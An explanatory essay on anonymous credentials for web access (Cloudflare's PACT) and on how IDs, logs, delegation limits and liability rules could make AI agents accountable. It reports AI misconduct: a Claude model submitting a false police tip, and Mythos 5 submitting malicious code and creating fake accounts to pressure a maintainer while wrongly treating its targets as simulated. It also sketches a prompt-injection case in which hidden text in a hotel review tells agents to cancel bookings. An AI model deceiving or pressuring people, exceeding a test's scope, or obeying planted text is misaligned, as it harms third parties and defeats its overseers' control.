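In June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan to make anonymous credentials work across the web. Shopify and three major browser makers, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, are helping to develop it, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

Mozilla argues that a site can control bots without knowing who its visitors are, as long as it can limit how much each visitor does. The limit works only if visitors can't escape it by creating new identities, so each identity has to be tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account.

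Suppose a traveller pays for a VPN, so an airline's website sees an IP address shared by thousands of people. Under PACT:

1. The VPN company gives the traveller's browser an Endorsement, which works like a token. PACT calls a company in this role an Anchor.
2. The airline's site asks for proof that the visitor isn't an unlimited bot. The browser sends the Endorsement to a Moderator, which sets the limits. This can be the airline itself or a company that serves many sites.
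3. The Moderator learns that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but not which one. It issues a Credential with a balance of, say, 50 pages.
4. The balance falls as the traveller opens pages. The Moderator can top it up for good behaviour or refuse to renew the Credential after abuse.

An AI agent could carry its user's Credential, and the user would then lose access if the agent misbehaved. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the technical design behind PACT, states that a site couldn't tell from the Credential whether the person or the agent was using it. This would help a disabled person who relies on an agent, unless something else about the agent's behaviour led the site to block it. An operator could also act as an Anchor for its own agents, which would let sites treat them differently from people.

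In the same design, the harm one attacker can do is X × E, where X is the number of requests they can make before losing a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements they hold. If each Credential allows 50 pages, an attacker with one Endorsement can get 50 pages, and one with twenty can get 1,000. Moderators will therefore prefer Anchors whose Endorsements are hard to collect, but those Endorsements will often be hard for poor or undocumented people to get too.

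Mozilla suggests that people with no Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA, opening an account or logging in through another company, so they would be no worse off than today. That is true only if sites keep those options, and Mozilla itself considers CAPTCHAs ineffective. It is too early to know what sites would do, because PACT has no launch date and in August its architecture was still an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted.

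### Anonymous bots and the price of entry

Rescorla and Barnes apply the same technique to bots. An Anchor would check a bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company or owns a domain, or by charging $100. The site would learn that the bot had passed, but not which bot it was.

A site could limit how many requests each bot makes, but it couldn't use the credential to ban a particular bot or audit its conduct. Rescorla and Barnes left these uses out to make it harder for sites to discriminate between bots. A shop couldn't single out a consumer group's price checker from the other bots that the same Anchor had approved. But it might show all of these bots different prices from the ones human shoppers see, and then the group still wouldn't learn what those shoppers pay.

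Who benefits from a scheme depends on what it requires for entry. Suppose each credential costs $100 and allows access to 1,000 pages a day. Someone who wants to copy a million pages a day would need 1,000 credentials, at a total of $100,000, while a volunteer whose agent reads ten pages a day would pay $100. Cutting the fee to $1 would help the volunteer but also reduce the copier's bill to $1,000. Requiring applicants to be registered companies would shut out most individuals, however much they could pay.

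### Small groups and powerful issuers

A credential hides its holder only among the people who could have shown the same one. If a charity for blind people were the only Anchor that a Moderator accepted, everyone who used its Endorsements would reveal a connection to the charity. If the Moderator accepted twenty Anchors, it couldn't tell which one had vouched for a visitor. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers could refuse to use an Endorsement until enough people hold one. But if the minimum were 10,000, a group with 300 members could never vouch for them on its own.

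A dishonest Moderator could also track its users by giving each a different starting balance, such as 1,001 for one person and 1,002 for another. During a later visit, it could keep testing and reducing the balance until it ran out, and the number of steps would identify the visitor. Browsers can prevent this by limiting how many checks they answer in one visit. They also have to avoid fetching an Endorsement at the moment a site asks for it, because the Anchor and the site could then match the times.

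Hiding which Anchor vouched for a visitor protects the visitor but makes it harder for sites to notice an Anchor that vouches for abusers. Mozilla warns that sites may respond by trusting only a few Anchors, which would become new gatekeepers. It proposes combining encrypted reports into a score for each Anchor without revealing anything about individual visitors.

Mozilla's design also subtly discourages Moderators from accepting lenient Anchors. A Moderator has to give every new Credential the same starting allowance, because a difference would reveal the Anchor. In practice, that allowance has to be safe for the weakest Anchor it accepts. If a Moderator would allow 50 pages to people with paid subscriptions but only 5 to people who had solved a puzzle, accepting both Anchors means that everyone starts with 5. A site that wants to please its subscribers therefore has a reason to reject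 the puzzle, which is the Anchor that would help people without money or documents.

It is also unclear who the Anchors will be. Cloudflare's announcement referred to sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" but did not name them, as Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* points out.

### Cloudflare's "pick two" and its test for when to stop

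Cloudflare claims that a system for controlling access can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but can have only two of these properties:

| Combination | What it gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized and anonymous | Accountability, because a blocked visitor can return under a new identity | The web by default |
| Decentralized and accountable | Anonymity | Logging in to a site through an account elsewhere |
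| Anonymous and accountable | Decentralization, because someone has to set and enforce rules | None in wide use, according to Cloudflare |

This is a useful description of existing systems and a reasonable warning about trade-offs, but Cloudflare offers no proof that all three are incompatible. PACT is designed to provide much of each. Any site could become an Anchor, visitors would stay anonymous, and those who misbehaved would lose their balance. Accountability would be limited, since someone with a second Endorsement could start again, and decentralization would depend on sites accepting more than a few large Anchors.

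Cloudflare also acknowledges that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". A token might show today that its holder solved a CAPTCHA. The same system could later require an Apple or Google account, or an attested device, which would exclude people with older devices. These are predictions, but the change would be easy because browsers and sites would already have the software.

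Cloudflare proposes that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still access the web. By this test, it thinks development should stop if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

The test would catch the kind of exclusion that worries the Internet Architecture Board. But it covers devices and software, so it could miss someone who has an ordinary phone but no bank card, subscription or identity document. A broader version would check whether a person with none of those three could still get in. Nobody has to apply either version, and by the time a system failed the test, many companies would depend on it.

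### Ways to keep a scheme optional

Free, automatic IDs modelled on Let's Encrypt would help people who run their own agents, but services might still distrust an agent they had never seen. The maker of a popular program may be able to solve this for its users. Goose, an open-source agent designed to run on people's own computers, was among the first four that Cloudflare recognised as signed agents in 2025, but people who write their own agents have no such maker to vouch for them.

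Having several issuers reduces the harm when one unfairly refuses an applicant. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, Cloudflare has published a format that lets other organisations keep their own lists of agents, and sites can choose which lists to use. A library association could list small archives, for example, though this would help only if sites used its list. But with too many incompatible issuers, an agent might need a new credential for every site. Rescorla and Barnes describe a good compromise, in which many issuers apply the same few sets of rules, much as certificate authorities do for websites.

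A right of appeal would help operators whom an issuer rejects or removes by mistake. At a minimum, they need to know the reason and have a person review the case. Cloudflare's promised explanations would be a start, but the company would still be judging its own decisions. Laxman also wants operators to be able to ask websites for access, as a longer-term goal. An appeal that takes a week can still help a developer, but it is too slow for someone who needs a train ticket tonight.

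That person would be better off with slower service than with a refusal, but the site has to limit each visitor separately so that an attacker can't crowd out the others. Suppose a site reserves capacity for 10 requests a second from visitors without an ID. Honest visitors send 5 a second and an attacker sends 95. If the site drops the excess at random, only one request in ten gets through, and an honest agent that needs six pages has to send about 60 requests. The site can set separate limits by IP address for most homes, but not for a VPN, where anonymous credentials would work better.

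The most promising safeguard is to require IDs only for consequential acts, such as moving money, signing a contract or opening private records. Archives, researchers and most people who run their own agents mainly read public pages, so they could carry on without an ID. This would also leave less to track, because an agent that opens 200 pages to find a flight and then buys one ticket would need an ID only for the purchase. The airline could still use cookies to link the purchase to the pages the agent opened on the airline's site.

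The rule would need to define "consequential" clearly, or a shop could count putting something in a basket. It would also leave the most serious exclusions in place, because applying for a pension or booking a doctor's appointment is consequential too. A pension office that required agents to have an ID would have to keep another way to apply, such as a phone line with enough staff to answer it.

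## What an ID adds to the accountability of autonomous agents

A pension office that requires agents to carry an ID presumably wants to hold someone accountable if an application is false. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an agent's acts, the forum could be a court, a regulator or a card network that settles disputed charges.

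An agent is a poor candidate for the role of actor. It can produce an explanation, but it has no money to lose, and its operator can replace it with an identical copy. The actor has to be a person or company, usually the operator or the user, and a forum can't question them until someone finds them. The political scientist Olsen, quoted in the introduction *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts establishing the facts and assigning responsibility as part of accountability itself. An ID helps mainly with these two tasks.

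### Four tasks after something goes wrong

Suppose a hotel discovers in the morning that agents cancelled 400 of its bookings overnight. It has four tasks:

- **Tracing** the act means finding out whose agents sent the cancellations. This is what an ID is for.
- **Explaining** it means finding out whether users gave a bad instruction, the software malfunctioned or an attacker interfered. An ID shows the hotel which operator to ask, but it doesn't contain the reasons.
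- **Stopping** the agents is easier with an ID, because the hotel can block them and alert the operator. The hotel could also just close its cancellation page.
- **Making someone pay** depends on the law, on contracts and on whether the responsible party has any money. An ID may supply a name for the claim.

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others. The hotel might stop the agents within a minute but never learn who ran them, or it might win a judgment against a company that can't pay.

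### From a cancelled booking to someone who owes money

To recover its losses, the hotel has to make four connections, and an ID helps with two of them.

| Connection | What an ID contributes | What else the hotel needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation to web request | Nothing | Its own log of which request caused which cancellation |
| Request to operator | A key published at a web address | Proof of which company controlled the address at the time |
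| Operator to user | At most a code for a session or account | The operator's account records, and a legal right to see them |
| Operator or user to liable party | Nothing | A contract, a delegation credential or a rule of law that assigns the loss |

Even the second connection can weaken over time. A signature proves only that the holder of a key signed parts of a request, and checking it requires the matching public key. By the time the dispute reaches court nine months later, the operator may have replaced its key and deleted the old one from its website. The hotel then needs its own copy of the old key, and preferably an independent archive showing that the operator had published it. If the hotel saved only the words "signature valid", the court would have to trust the hotel's record without being able to check the signature.

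The third connection depends on how long the operator keeps its records. Chan and colleagues (2024) leave open how long an ID should stay accessible after a session ends, but point out that financial institutions must keep records for set periods. An operator without such a duty might delete the session's records before the hotel complains. Keeping them is also risky, because attackers could steal them and an overreaching government could demand to know who was behind particular sessions.

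### How much time an ID saves in a scam investigation

Chan and colleagues give an example of scam phone calls in which the police follow the links between sub-agents' IDs back to the user who started the scam. They concede that the police could trace IP addresses instead, if the phone company had recorded them, so the IDs would mainly save time. If the agents make 1,000 calls a day and one in 500 succeeds, shortening the investigation from twenty days to five would still prevent 15,000 calls and about 30 frauds.

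IDs are weakest at linking an agent's activity across operators. Suppose the scammer's first agent runs at one company and opens sessions at two others. Those companies can record the first agent's ID only if it presents one, and the scammer can tell it not to or open the accounts by hand. The police would then have to connect three apparently unrelated accounts through payments or IP addresses, the slow work that IDs were supposed to avoid. Signed caller ID, which verifies a caller's number but not their intentions, did not clearly reduce robocalls either.

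### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the site never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

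If the agent had signed its requests and the site had checked and saved the signatures, the police would have had Anthropic's web address from the first day. An investigator who doubted the tip could have contacted the company immediately. But nobody was investigating the tip, so the address would probably have sat in the spam records too. A signature would have helped more if the site had automatically reported signed spam to the operator. Anthropic might then have found out in July, if someone there had read the reports.

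The police site accepts tips without a name, and a witness may have good reason to withhold one, so the police could not solve the problem by requiring every visitor to sign. A signing rule for agents alone would mainly bind operators willing to follow it, because the police could not tell an agent that doesn't sign from a frightened witness.

Much of what Bovens describes happened without an ID. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this kind of behaviour, and the company notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. The police publicly criticised Anthropic, and Prokerala reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic's explanation was incomplete because it withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses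 in their systems.

### An attack on a software project

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious incident. During a cyber security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

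If the institute's network had signed every request the agent sent, the site hosting the project could have seen that one operator was behind several accounts posing as independent supporters of the code. A maintainer who knew that would have been much harder to pressure.

This works only if the agent can't avoid signing. An agent that invents people to get its code approved might also send requests through a program that doesn't sign them. The operator therefore has to add the signature somewhere the agent can't interfere, such as where the test network connects to the internet. But an operator who can add signatures there could also block the request, which would have prevented the incident.

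A signature also doesn't show whether code is malicious. If the maintainer had seen that a contribution came from a British government institute, they might even have trusted it more.

A separate investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulations to explain the attack. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An agent's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why it acted, so investigators also need a record of what it read and did.

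In both cases the operator came forward, so neither incident shows how well an ID would expose an operator that wanted to hide.

### When a valid ID points to the wrong party

A hijacked agent still has a valid ID. Suppose the 400 cancellations happened because someone hid text in a review of a rival hotel, telling any agent that read it to cancel bookings at the first hotel. Each agent would sign its requests correctly, so the hotel would trace the cancellations to innocent operators and users. Chan and colleagues warn that people falsely accused because of an ID may lack the money or expertise to defend themselves. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive or rely on it alone, and that a compromised ID be marked as compromised for everyone who can see it.

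An operator's log could clear these users by showing that their agents had read the review. But the operator controls the log, and may want to change it if it shows that its own safeguards failed. One solution is to chain the records together. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and the fingerprint of record i also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record and hᵢ is its fingerprint. Suppose the operator has 100 records and gives the last fingerprint to an outside party. If the operator later changes record 40, fingerprints 40 to 100 change, and the last one no longer matches the outside copy. The method exposes later changes, but it can't reveal that the operator originally wrote a false record or left one out.

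Limits on delegation would help more in this case. If each agent's credential covered only its own user's booking, the hotel could refuse any attempt to cancel someone else's. An agent could still cancel its own user's room, but one malicious instruction would do much less damage.

Stolen keys create a different problem, because an honest operator and a dishonest one can both claim that a thief signed a request. The service has to log when each request arrived, because the signer chooses the time in the signature. The law could then assign the loss according to whether the request arrived before or after the operator reported the theft. American law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and to nothing for use after the holder reports the card missing. For agents, it might make more sense to hold the operator responsible for everything signed with its key until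 it reports the theft, because the operator can protect the key and the service can't. This would require a reliable way to report stolen keys, which the draft standard for signed requests lacks.

People can also lend an ID to someone else or use it to buy something for them, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues suggest that users may hesitate to lend their IDs because a borrower could do lasting damage to their reputation. That won't deter people with no reputation to protect, and a fraudster could pay them for their IDs.

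### Companies with nothing to lose

Victims can trace an agent to the company behind it and still recover nothing. A fraudster could register a company, publish a key on its new website and have an agent collect 80,000 euros in deposits for flats that don't exist. The victims could trace the agent to the company in minutes, but find that its account is empty and its registered director is a stand-in.

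Checking a company's owners before issuing an ID would make this harder. Services could also require operators to have insurance, as many countries do for drivers. Ordinary liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so fraud victims would need a deposit or guarantee that covered it. An insurer would want to know an operator's past incidents before setting a price. An ID could connect those incidents, but only if the operator couldn't discard its record by starting a new company.

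Insurance would also raise the cost of entry. A premium of 300 euros a year is trivial for Meta but might end a volunteer's project. Requiring insurance only above a certain transaction value would spare most volunteers while still covering the deposits on the flats.

### Following a task from agent to agent

Accountability can also be lost when one agent passes part of its task to another. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, states that each step should be able to narrow an agent's authority but never widen it. Existing tokens usually fix permissions when the issuer creates them. After several steps, an outside service often can't verify that a later agent has stayed within an earlier agent's limits, especially when the agents belong to organisations that have no agreement with each other.

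Narrowing each permission is also not enough to enforce a budget. Suppose a user lets an agent spend 100 euros on a trip, and the agent lets one sub-agent spend 60 euros on a hotel and another spend 50 euros on a train. Each sub-agent's limit is below 100 euros, but together they can spend 110. Someone has to keep track of the total, as with the two airline tickets that each cost less than the limit.

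Older systems can also interrupt the chain. A booking platform might receive a signed delegation and then contact the hotel with an ordinary API key, so the hotel's log would show only the platform. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on AUDIT, a proposed IETF project, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys or other login methods.

AUDIT is meant to make such chains traceable. Kühlewind (2026) proposed it in May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that communication between agents across many services creates serious problems for auditing and accountability. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July, but scheduled a 90-minute one for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda included the difference between logging and auditing, and examples from consumers and businesses. The IETF ruled out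 presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a working group should cover.

Any company can log what happens on its own systems, but an auditor has to combine logs from several companies and check that none of them has changed its part. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), the draft behind the proposal, describes records that would let an auditor reconstruct the chain from what the user intended to what the agents did, including changes in who had delegated what. Its table of contents lists financial transactions and long-running autonomous agents among the uses, according to the IETF.

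This would help with the sub-agents, but a full trail could reveal a lot about the user. In the trip example, a hotel disputing one night's charge doesn't need to know why the user was travelling. Each company could keep its own records, and the auditor could request only the relevant ones if a dispute arose. The scheme would still depend on every company in the chain keeping records, and a fraudulent company would have a strong incentive not to keep them.

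### Who should pay

Flanagan suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent, particularly one that does something consequential. An agent might exceed the user's budget, buy something the user had expressly ruled out, or disclose confidential information while doing a legitimate task. Identifying the parties does not settle who is liable, because the user and operator may each blame the other.

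Deciding who bears a loss is easier when the user's instruction was clear. If the user set a limit of 100 euros and the agent spent 130, the operator should usually bear the loss, because it controls the software that exceeded the limit. If the user asked for "a cheap flight" and disliked the result, the operator has a better defence. The wording of the instruction doesn't settle who is responsible for leaked information, where it matters what the user chose to share and what protection the operator had promised.

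Instructions are less helpful when an agent does something that nobody asked for. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, stressed that the agent in the British test tried to deceive real people without being told to. A delegation credential might show that the agent's operator had authorized a security test, but not who should compensate a maintainer whose project the agent had damaged. A good argument for holding the operator responsible is that it chose the model, gave it internet access and could have restricted it.

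A register of users could lead to the wrong people being held responsible. Suppose an operator installs an update that makes 3,000 customers' agents book every trip twice. Estonia's planned register links an agent's code to the person it acts for, so it would identify the 3,000 customers, who did nothing wrong. It would identify the operator only if operators were recorded too. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeals court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. If other courts extended that reasoning to liability for damage, it could also shift responsibility to users.

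Courts can hold companies responsible without giving the software an identity. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Tracing responsibility was easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own site, but it would be harder in a dispute involving four companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's 2026 proposal to give AI systems lasting legal identities might eventually let the law penalise an agent directly. A victim could still collect compensation only if the agent had assets, or if a person or company had to pay on its behalf.

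The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defective agent injures someone or damages their property, they can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wasted fare, so it would not resolve most disputes over bookings.

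### Which acts need an ID

Chan and colleagues would require IDs mainly for acts such as making large payments and contacting people. Both incidents in July 2026 involved contacting people, so such a rule could have covered them.

The rule would have to apply to acts, not to types of agent or website. The Claude model in Philadelphia was an ordinary visitor to a public page until it submitted the form. The police could let agents read about unsolved cases without an ID and request a signature only when an agent sends a tip. The police couldn't reliably detect an agent that ignored the request, but careful operators could make their software sign every form it submits, even where no signature is requested.

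Reading can also do damage if thousands of agents overload a site at once. The site can limit their requests without knowing who runs them. An owner who wants compensation for the outage will need to trace the agents, but that is a weak reason to identify everyone whose agent reads a timetable.

For acts in between, an agent could carry its user's encrypted name. The shop would store it with the order, and only a court-approved body could decrypt it after a complaint. If 10,000 people bought something and three committed fraud, the other 9,997 would normally stay anonymous. But that body would become an attractive target for attackers, and a government could pressure it to decrypt more names.

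Sometimes nobody needs to be traced, because a rule already determines who bears the loss. If shops had to pay for fraud by agents they admitted without an ID, each could decide whether the extra sales were worth the risk. A bookshop selling 15-euro paperbacks might admit such agents and accept an occasional loss, while a jeweller would probably ask for an ID.
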